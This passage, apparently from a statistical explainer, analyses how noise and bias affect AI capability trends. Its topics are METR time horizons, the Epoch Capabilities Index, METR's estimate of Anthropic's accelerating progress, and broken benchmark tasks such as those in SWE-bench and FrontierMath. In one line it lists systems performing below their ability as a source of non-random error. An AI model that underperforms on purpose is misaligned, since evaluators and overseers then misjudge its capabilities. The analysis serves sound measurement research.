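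The flatter curve overstates the 50% horizon, which is longer than the best-measured task length, and understates the 80% horizon, which is shorter. If a weaker system succeeded half the time at the best-measured length, flattening its curve would barely change its 50% horizon but would still lower its 80% horizon.

Errors in the recorded task times add to the upward bias at the long end of the suite. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, so success on those tasks makes a system look more capable than it is.

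METR used SIMEX, the method that adds noise and extrapolates back to zero, to estimate the size of these effects. Barry made 200 noisy copies of the data at each noise level and gave Opus 4.6 these corrected horizons:

| Curve | 50% horizon | Change | 80% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | +9% |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 1 h 25 min | +11% |
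| Logistic with one slope for all systems | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | −6% |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | +9% |

The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats failing a task as a death. The changes are relative to the same curve without the correction. The shared-slope model needed little correction because its 50% horizon was already a little over eight hours. The ratio of its two horizons suggests a slope of about 0.84, compared with 0.6 when Opus 4.6 has its own slope. After correction, all four curves give a 50% horizon between about seven and eight hours.

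These corrections are very uncertain. The note estimates that timing noise inflates the 50% horizons of leading systems and that they should be cut by about 30%, though the right cut could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. It suggests raising 80% horizons by about 20%, with a range of 0% to 50%. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon rose by between 0% and 150% (a 95% range). The noise made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Opus 4.5.

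A cruder check, which capped every human completion time at eight hours, had a smaller effect, lowering the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10–15%. Some horizons remained above eight hours, so they don't depend on a few tasks whose human times were badly overestimated.

The correction also assumes that the error is classical, and SIMEX can't test this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding noise produces the same kind of rising trend when the original error is Berkson. In one example, SIMEX changed a quantity that needed no correction. The change was 5.5% with Berkson error of the size METR found for single timings, and 9.9% with error of the size it found for estimates. The quantity describes how a system's risk of failure changes during a task, so these percentages don't apply to time horizons. But the error in researchers' estimates could well be partly Berkson,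 for example if a researcher gives similar tasks the same round number.

METR has not built a timing correction into its published horizons. As of August 2026, the update log on its results page listed no change of method after the March fix. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

### A joint fit of difficulty, ability and trend

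Moss posted a Bayesian reanalysis on the forum LessWrong in February 2026. It fits all the systems, tasks and release dates in one model:

P(success) = logistic(discrimination × (ability − difficulty));

difficulty = constant + slope × log(human time) + task effect;

ability = trend at the release date + system effect.

Discrimination varies between tasks in this model, while the slope varies between systems in METR's model. The task effect lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

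The task effects were large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI systems as a typical task that takes humans 4.7 times as long. A ten-minute task at that level is as hard as a typical 47-minute task. At two standard deviations, it matches a typical task of more than three and a half hours.

Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's sequential estimate was 131 days, which is also 4.3 months. The agreement is unsurprising because noise in a regression's outcome does not bias the slope if it is unrelated to the predictor.

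The data did not show which shape the trend follows. Moss tried a straight line in ability (which means exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. The four predicted left-out data about equally well, with scores that differed by no more than about six units of log probability and Brier scores (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) all about 0.067. But the straight line predicted a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average and the quadratic in November 2027, while the S-curve almost never reached it.

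Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, and propose an S-curve instead. METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Moss's result is consistent with that objection, but it also means that the data can't rule out a slowdown.

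### Typical and marginal 80% horizons

The main disagreement is over 80% horizons, because they can be defined in two ways when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The typical horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding on a randomly drawn task of that length.

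Suppose a system has an 88% chance of success on a typical one-hour task, which is 2 in log-odds. If half of all one-hour tasks are 3 log-odds units harder and half are 3 units easier, its chance of success is logistic(−1) ≈ 27% on the harder tasks and logistic(5) ≈ 99% on the easier ones, for an average of 63%. The harder tasks lower the average far more than the easier ones raise it, because success can't exceed 100%. At 50% the two effects cancel, so the definitions agree.

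Someone deciding whether to give a system an unfamiliar task of a given length needs the marginal horizon. Moss argued that METR reports something close to the typical horizon and therefore overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, while Moss's model gave a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. For the best systems, the marginal horizon was about six minutes.

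Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to marginal. METR's fit uses every run on every one-hour task, hard or easy. In the example above, the success rate across those runs would be 63%, and the fit could not recover the 88%. Barry agreed. A model with an explicit effect for each task has to average over those effects to get the marginal horizon, but a model without them produces a flatter curve that already includes the variation between tasks.

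Moss then conceded that METR's method should not be called typical, but doubted that it was marginal either, because it never explicitly averages over task effects. The claim that METR's 80% horizons are too long by an order of magnitude still appears in the post's title and summary.

Kwa and Barry's argument is stronger on this point, because a curve fitted to average success rates estimates average success rates, whether or not the model includes task effects. But the estimates are accurate only if the logistic shape is roughly right, and METR's note found that other shapes can double the estimated 80% horizon.

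The size of Moss's gap between the typical and marginal horizons is also hard to explain. In Kwa's comparison, for what was probably Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal one was 5, a 22-fold difference. Scatter in task difficulty, which Moss gave as the reason, can explain only part of this. If every task had the same discrimination and difficulty were normally distributed, a 4.7-fold standard deviation could make the typical horizon at most 4.7^0.84 ≈ 3.7 times as long as the marginal one, which would then be at least 30 minutes. (The exponent is 0.84 because 80% of a normal distribution lies below 0.84 standard deviations above the mean.) Something else in the model, such as variation in discrimination, must account for the rest.

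Barry had built a separate Bayesian model that also uses the marginal definition. For recent leading systems, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, though the differences were mostly within the estimates' uncertainty. Its 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too, which Barry partly attributed to its data selection. Barry had not published the model's details at the time.

Two Bayesian models define the 80% horizon the same way, but one puts it at about a tenth of METR's figure and the other at about twice that figure. Barry's best guess was that the results differ because the models treat estimated human times differently. Moss's model uses one spread for all tasks, so it counts errors in the estimates as real differences in difficulty. Barry's model handles estimated and timed tasks separately and calculates horizons from only the timed ones.

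METR's noise model suggests how much error in the human times could matter. A 4.7-fold standard deviation is 1.55 in log units, or a variance of about 2.4. The error in an estimated time has a variance of 1.05² ≈ 1.1, nearly half of that. For a task with three timings, the error variance is only about 0.2. Moss had already warned that treating human times as known made the intervals too narrow, and expected modeling the timings to shrink the gap between typical and marginal horizons. In the later discussion, Moss added that current estimates of 80% horizons depend mostly on the prior.

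In July 2026, a data science student reported in an unreviewed comment under Moss's post that they had added the missing timing stage. Very large errors in individual timings were more common than METR's lognormal noise model predicts. A Student t-distribution predicted timings left out of the fit better than a lognormal one, by 67 units of log probability. The Weibull distribution, which Moss had suggested, did worse than both.

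The student also fitted a trend with a bend in early 2024 and much faster growth afterwards, but it fitted the data only slightly better than a straight line. Increasing the assumed error in researchers' estimates from 0.8 to 1.25 log units made little difference to the results. The comment included no new 80% horizons, so it does not settle the dispute.

### A joint fit with a curved difficulty scale

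Moss and METR both assume that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in a reanalysis of 26 systems published in October 2026. In their fuller model,

difficulty = f(log human time) + family effect + task effect,

where f is a smooth, increasing curve that the data determine. The spread of the family and task effects can change with task length. All systems have the same slope, as in the version that predicted best in METR's note, and a beta-binomial distribution allows for correlated runs. The correlation is strong. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task would all have the same result. In the data, 83% do.

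The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat, so a 30-minute task in the suite is barely harder for AI systems than a 2-minute one. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A flat stretch also makes horizons within it unstable. If success barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a small shift in a system's success rate moves its 50% horizon a long way. For some systems in this range, mostly from the GPT-4 era, the new 50% horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

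Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by holding out whole task families and scoring the predictions in twelve ways. The fuller model scored better on all twelve than the straight-line model with a shared slope, as did a simpler model that only replaced the line with a curve. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The three models' curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so this test does little to resolve the disputed horizons of systems like Opus 4.6.

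The fuller model also estimates each system's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The model's own horizons match them less closely. METR's straight-line fit therefore seems to measure ability well, even though some of its horizons are poor estimates of task length. The straight-line assumption may matter little when the horizons are used only to rank systems or measure relative progress.

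Nguyen and Fithian also tried fitting the stages in sequence. They first estimated difficulties and abilities from the runs alone, with a Rasch model, and then fit the curve between human time and difficulty. The predictions were nearly as good as those of the joint models. In this sequence, unlike METR's, the human times come last and don't influence the difficulties.

Liu and colleagues used the same order to predict human times for the Cybench tasks that at least one AI system had solved. Their predictions were within a factor of two of the actual time for 92.3% of those tasks. In METR's data, assumptions about the curve's shape and the spread of difficulty have mattered more than whether the analyst fits the stages jointly.

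### What repeated runs reveal about human times

Some analysts have also used METR's curves to study how the risk of failure changes during a task. In February 2026, for example, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that this risk declines as an AI agent gets further into it. Zhao proves that the curves can't support that conclusion. If some tasks are much harder than others, the long tasks that a system completes are mostly the easy ones, and the average risk appears to fall even if the risk is constant or rising within every task.

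Repeated runs can help show whether the risk of failure per minute of human time changes during a task. If it is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. The task length at which two runs both succeed with a given probability should then be half the length at which a single run does. A ratio of single-run length to two-run length below two suggests that risk rises during a task, and a ratio above two suggests that it falls. The method assumes, among other things, that runs of the same task are independent and that the distribution of difficulty is the same at every length.

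For all the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the median ratio across systems was about 1.6, and the 95% interval was entirely below two for nine of the ten leading systems. For only the tasks with timed human attempts, the median was about 1.7, and none of the ten intervals was entirely below two. For only the tasks with estimated times, it was almost exactly two. Zhao could not determine whether the discrepancy came from errors in the human times or from differences between the two groups of tasks.

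## How does noise in capability scores affect trends and forecasts?

METR has measured time horizons for only a few dozen systems. To follow more systems over longer periods, analysts combine published scores from many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines them into a single score for each system. These scores are estimates, so errors in them also affect any trend fitted to them.

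### How the index joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. Each system has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = logistic(α × (C − D)).

This is the two-parameter item response model with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using least squares with a penalty on extreme values. To fix the scale, they set the slope of WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

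The fit gives every score the same weight, so a result from a few dozen tasks counts as much as one from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with roughly 16,000 questions. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make its results count twice. The paper's error bars show how far a capability estimate can move before the fit gets 5% worse. They measure sensitivity rather than standard error, so they have no stated chance of containing the true value.

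A single number also can't describe a system with uneven skills. Claude models did better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. A system's index score therefore depends partly on which benchmarks it was tested on.

### How sparse overlap creates shared error

The 1,324 scores cover only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Old benchmarks become too easy and new ones replace them, so models from different years often share few benchmarks. Ho and colleagues excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which improved the overlap but left it incomplete.

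Suppose only three systems have attempted both an old set of benchmarks and a new one. Each gives an estimate of the difference in difficulty between the sets, with an independent standard error of 3 index points. The average of the three estimates has a standard error of 3/√3 ≈ 1.7 points. Any error in that average shifts the scores of all systems tested only on the new benchmarks by the same amount, and testing more such systems doesn't reduce the error.

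The effect of scoring errors on a trend depends on the type of curve fitted. If all the systems released in the year after a suspected bend score 4 points too high, fitting two separate lines gives a false jump but the correct slopes. If the lines have to meet at the bend, and earlier data fix their height there, the second line tilts upwards to fit the later points. With releases spread evenly over the year, its slope is 1.5 × 4 = 6 points a year too high.

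Few systems do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where they provide little information about difficulty. Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. That error could also inflate the capability estimates of the few systems that do well.

### What a trend line carries forward

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the systems that set a new record when released. Capability at this frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The team then extended the line to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon, using the relationship between the two measures among systems that have both (R² = 0.85):

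horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The published forecast is a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The uncertainty in the slope is enough to reproduce both ends. Three years of growth from GPT-5's 2.65 gives a capability of 4.00 at the lower slope and 4.66 at the higher one, which the formula converts to 2.6 and 30 weeks of 168 hours each. The interval therefore leaves out errors in GPT-5's score, in the conversion formula and in the assumption of a straight line. (The central slope gives about eight weeks, so the published 17 is closer to the midpoint of the interval than to the formula's own forecast.)

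The standard error of the trend line's slope already includes independent noise in the scores. It doesn't include error that the scores share, because shared error doesn't scatter the points around the line.

Choosing only record-setting systems adds an upward bias, because a lucky score is more likely to set a record. If two systems have the same capability and their scores have independent standard errors of 2 points, the higher score is on average 1.1 points too high. With eight such systems, the highest score is on average 2.8 points too high. A constant bias would not change the trend's slope, but if the number of releases rose from two to eight a year, the frontier would appear to gain an extra 1.7 points.

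### Finding a bend in the trend

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration. They fitted two connected lines, used the data to date the bend, and reported an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold. In simulations with moderate noise where the rate of progress doubled for all models, the method detected the change within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

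When the simulated progress did not accelerate, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose the prior chance of a real acceleration is one in five and the method catches every real one. The chance that a reported acceleration is real is then only

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38) ≈ 0.40.

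On real data, the method placed a bend in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units per year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio is 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, not to prove them.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. The curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. Each curve is fitted to early data and used to predict later data, then refitted as each new observation is added. The main criterion is the average error over the six months following each fitting period.

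On every measure except WeirdML V2, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. A single straight line fitted WeirdML V2 best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent training has not focused on problems like WeirdML's, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools, but adds that a change in trend may be hard to detect with only about a year of earlier data.

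The analysis weights all scores equally and does not carry forward their standard errors. It tests robustness by dropping one observation or a block of data at a time and checking whether a different curve then fits best. This shows whether a single system decides the result, but it can't reveal an error that many systems share. The three measures that show acceleration are not independent evidence, because they cover many of the same systems and Epoch AI's mathematics benchmarks are also used to compute the ECI.

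Analyzing only record-setting models is a less likely explanation. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records, and reached the same broad conclusion. However, several accelerating curves gave almost equally good predictions, so the data don't determine a precise growth rate.

### The uncertainty in a ratio of slopes

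Analysts often summarise an acceleration by dividing the later slope by the earlier one. Suppose a company's models improved by 14 points a year before a bend and by 26 points a year after it, with standard errors of 2 and 5. The ratio is 26/14 ≈ 1.86. If the errors in the two slopes are independent, its standard error is approximately

1.86 × √[(2/14)² + (5/26)²] ≈ 0.45.

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated ratio gives an interval from 0.98 to 2.73, which just includes 1, or no acceleration. But the difference between the slopes is 12 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4, and its interval excludes zero. The two results conflict because a ratio with an uncertain denominator does not have a symmetrical distribution. Fieller's method instead keeps every ratio R for which 26 − 14R is within 1.96 of its own standard errors from zero. This gives an interval from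 1.09 to 2.94, which excludes 1 and so agrees with the test of the difference.

Errors in the two slopes are often correlated. When the lines meet at the bend, an error that raises their meeting point makes the first line steeper and the second flatter. A correlation of −0.5 would increase the standard error of the ratio of the slopes from 0.45 to 0.54. An error that stretches the whole scale by 10% doesn't affect the ratio, because it multiplies both slopes by the same factor.

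These calculations assume the date of the bend is known. An analyst who instead searches for the date that produces the largest change will tend to overestimate the ratio. This is one reason Ho and colleagues' method could produce so many false alarms.

An unevenly stretched scale can make steady progress look like it is accelerating, even with perfect data. On a test with four options per question, a system that knows none of the answers still scores about 25% by guessing. Suppose the log-odds of knowing an answer rise by 1 each year, so the share of answers a system knows goes from 12% to 27%, 50% and 73%. With guessing, the scores are 34%, 45%, 63% and 80%. Converting these scores to log-odds without correcting for guessing would give yearly gains of 0.47, 0.70 and 0.86, so progress would look 1.8 times as fast in the third year as in the first.

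Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that scores range from 0% to 100%, although they acknowledge that guessing sets a 25% floor on four-option multiple-choice tests. Combining many benchmarks should reduce the resulting distortion. For WeirdML V2, Epoch AI subtracted the guessing rate before fitting the index.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which METR calls the AECI. According to notes titled *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The internal and public results have little overlap, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

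*Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on one of Anthropic's models, suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch AI's. Constant inflation would not affect the slope, so inflation would distort the ratio of slopes only if it began or grew during the period studied.

According to the news site Infobae, Anthropic reported in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's research, with access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's main estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

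METR's ratio is higher than Anthropic's because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Those models also help distinguish a faster trend from a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi accepts that the public models alone could fit one jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models fit that explanation poorly.

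The confidence interval leaves out uncertainty about how to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Both 1.1 and 1.4 are below the bottom of the interval.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises two explanations METR offered for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. The earlier slope is the denominator of the ratio, so in the invented example, raising it from 14 to 18.6 points a year would reduce the ratio from 1.86 to 1.4.

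METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range reflects the team's judgement about the data, the index and other evidence, so it is not a confidence interval. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but a ratio of slopes can't show what caused the change.

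Outsiders can't fully check these judgements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The uncertainty also affects safety decisions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

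### Do verifiable benchmarks measure progress on real work?

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a program can mark, and developers can train models on such tasks more easily because success is simple to reward. If progress sped up only on these tasks, an index could measure the acceleration precisely and still mislead readers about progress on ordinary work. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own results, which mostly concern programming and mathematics.

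Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger version of the objection, using data OpenAI and Google have released on their internal AI use. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and AI completes much shorter ones than the benchmark trends suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle internally at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's trend predicts.

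This is good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of real project a system can handle, but weaker evidence about acceleration. Staff may give better models harder work, so success rates would understate progress, and a few months is a short period for measuring a trend. The data also come from companies other than the one METR studied.

METR recognises that the estimated acceleration could be too high or too low. In its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR lists the index's focus on verifiable tasks as one reason the acceleration may be overestimated. It also cites evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

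### Direct and two-step forecasts

A developer planning a large model may want to predict its score on a particular benchmark. A direct forecast relates the score to something known in advance, such as the release date or the amount of computation used in training. A two-step forecast first predicts an intermediate quantity, then uses it to predict the score.

Loss is a common intermediate quantity for language models. It measures how little probability the model gives to the correct text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used loss to forecast the performance of its largest Llama 3 model. Meta trained smaller models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² arithmetic operations and used them to relate computation to the loss on correct answers. It then related that loss to accuracy, using both these models and older ones trained with more computation. The forecast extrapolated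 over four orders of magnitude and only slightly underestimated the final score.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) also uses loss on the task itself, but with a fixed series of small models. Other researchers have used the general training loss as the intermediate step. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) skips the loss and fits a formula that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training computation. It concludes that this simple relationship also predicts accuracy well, so the intermediate step isn't always necessary.

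A two-step forecast must carry forward the errors from both steps. Suppose the first step predicts a loss of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.02, and the second step is

log-odds of a correct answer = 10 × (0.70 − loss).

The predicted accuracy is logistic(1) ≈ 73%. The standard error of 0.02 in the predicted loss becomes 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 in log-odds. If models also scatter around the second formula with a standard deviation of 0.15 in log-odds, the total standard error is √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25, or about 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. Treating the predicted loss as exact would give only 2.9 points.

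In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods, some direct and some two-step. The direct methods predict benchmark scores from inputs such as computation or release date. The two-step methods use either an Elo rating based on people's choices between models' answers or the main pattern of variation in scores across benchmarks. The team tested the methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard by forecasting results that were already known.

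Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to predict Elo ratings, and Elo ratings to predict agents' success on three benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026, they forecast 54% for general-purpose agents built with little effort to get the best from the model, and 87% for state-of-the-art agents. The 33-point gap comes from how the models are used, so a forecast is hard to interpret without that information. The forecasts leave out gains from letting models do more computation while answering, so the team thought they might be too low.

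Noise in an intermediate rating can bias such forecasts. The second step predicts success from the rating, so classical error in the rating flattens the slope. In a hypothetical dataset, the average system succeeds 12% of the time (−2 in log-odds), and two years of progress in its true rating would raise this to 50% (0 in log-odds). If the ratings have a reliability of 0.9, the second step captures only nine tenths of the gain in log-odds, and the forecast is logistic(−0.2) ≈ 45%. A direct regression of log-odds on release date avoids this bias because the dates are exact.

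Two-step methods still have an advantage when the intermediate quantity is precise but the benchmark scores are noisy. For example, small models may all score near chance on a hard benchmark while their loss improves steadily. The second step can also use models from outside the planned series, as Meta's did. The safest way to choose a method is to test each one in full on later models, because a good fit at each step doesn't guarantee an accurate final forecast.

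An uncertain slope can make estimates that depend on it much more uncertain, as Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress shows. They first estimated how much capability rises with training computation within three generations of Llama models. A tenfold increase in computation raised capability by about 0.28 units in one generation and 0.46 in another. They then used the average slope to calculate how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Their central estimate was a sixfold reduction each year, but the range across generations was wide, from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction, because the slope appears inside an exponential.

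### A joint alternative: latent regression

A latent regression puts the trend inside the item response model instead of fitting it to finished scores. To study the effect of model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the analyst can write

P(success) = logistic(ability − difficulty);

ability = a + b × log₁₀(size) + deviation.

The analyst estimates the difficulties, the abilities, the slope b and the spread of the deviations together from the individual marks. Models with many marks influence the line more than models with few, so the analyst doesn't need to supply a standard error for each score. Ability is the outcome of this regression and size is known, so noise in the marks doesn't flatten the slope. Partial pooling doesn't flatten it either, because it moves the ability estimate for a model with few marks towards the value expected for its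 size, not towards the average of all models. Moss's model of METR's data has the same structure, with release date in place of size.

Forecasts from a latent regression should include both the uncertainty in the line and the deviations of individual models from it. Suppose a tenfold increase in size raises ability by 0.8, with a standard error of 0.1, and individual models deviate from the line with a standard deviation of 0.5. If models of the current size average 50% on a typical task, the forecast for models ten times that size is logistic(0.8) ≈ 69%. The 95% interval is 65% to 73% for the average model of that size and 45% to 86% for an individual model.

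Pooling can hide a change in the trend, just as it can hide an outlying domain. Suppose systems normally deviate from an index trend by 2 points, and a new system scores 10 points above it with a standard error of 4. The joint fit places the system only 2 points above the old trend, even if it is the first sign of a real acceleration. An analyst looking for an acceleration should therefore also fit a model that allows the trend to change.

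Models of the same size can also differ in training data, training methods and reasoning effort, and models from one developer tend to share these features. Treating their deviations as independent would make the interval for b too narrow. A random effect for each model family allows for the shared deviations, and a separate slope for each family allows for differences like those Ho and colleagues found between generations of Llama.

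## Which errors cannot be treated as random noise?

Latent regression can account for random noise in a trend's uncertainty, but it can't remove an error that pushes every run in the same direction. Collecting more data can make the reported interval more misleading. Suppose a flaw in a benchmark lowers a system's score by 3 points. If the standard error is 4 points, the usual 95% interval contains the true value 88% of the time. With sixteen times as much data, the standard error falls to 1 point, and the interval contains the true value only 15% of the time.

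Errors that cannot be treated as random noise come from broken tasks, cheating, systems that perform below their ability, and tests that partly measure something other than the intended capability.

### Broken tasks

A task is broken if its scoring rule rejects correct work or accepts incorrect work. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a later audit in which at least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features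 missing from the description. The engineers had to read the tests to find these flaws, because the 64 runs showed only which tasks o3 often failed.

The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no system could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the best result at the time, 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign of contamination, where a model has seen the tasks or their solutions in training. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some tasks. Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, probably by different amounts for different systems, so the same correction would not work for every system.

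OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731), while teams of five engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

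The best system passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it passed at least 105. Some tests were too lax and accepted incomplete fixes, but the agents found this to be the main fault in only about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. The best system must therefore have passed some broken tasks with other main faults, perhaps by guessing an unstated requirement or knowing the original solution.

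Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult problems written by mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June, after human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, leaving 338. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a secondary account, reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left rankings mostly unchanged.

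Wrong answer keys would act like a judge with a sensitivity below 1, because some correct answers would be marked wrong. If a fifth of the keys are wrong and systems never match them by luck, true success rates of 80% and 40% become scores of 64% and 32%.

### Bounds on the score

An evaluator who suspects that some tasks are broken, but doesn't know which, can still calculate the highest and lowest success rates that the data allow. Suppose a system solves 62 of 100 tasks, and up to 10 of the other 38 are unsolvable. Its success rate on valid tasks is 62% if all 100 are valid and 62/90 ≈ 68.9% if 10 are unsolvable, so the true rate lies within that range.

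These bounds assume that every pass was genuine. If up to five of the 62 passes were incomplete fixes that got through lax tests, the lower limit falls to 57%. An audit that covers only failed tasks can't reveal such passes, and discarding the broken tasks it finds always raises the score. Auditors should therefore check a sample of passed tasks too.

The bounds also leave out random error. If the tasks are an independent sample from a wider population, the Wilson interval extends down to 52% around the lower bound and up to 78% around the upper one. Adding many more tasks in the same proportions would shrink this range towards 62% to 68.9%, but no further. Checking the 38 failures for unsolvable tasks would narrow the bounds themselves. If six were unsolvable, the success rate on valid tasks would be 62/94 ≈ 66%.

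A few broken tasks matter far more when the evaluator wants to measure high reliability. If 1% of tasks are unsolvable, a system that succeeds on half of the valid tasks scores 49.5%, a trivial error. But a system that succeeds on 99% of the valid tasks scores about 98%, so its failure rate appears to be 2% instead of 1%.

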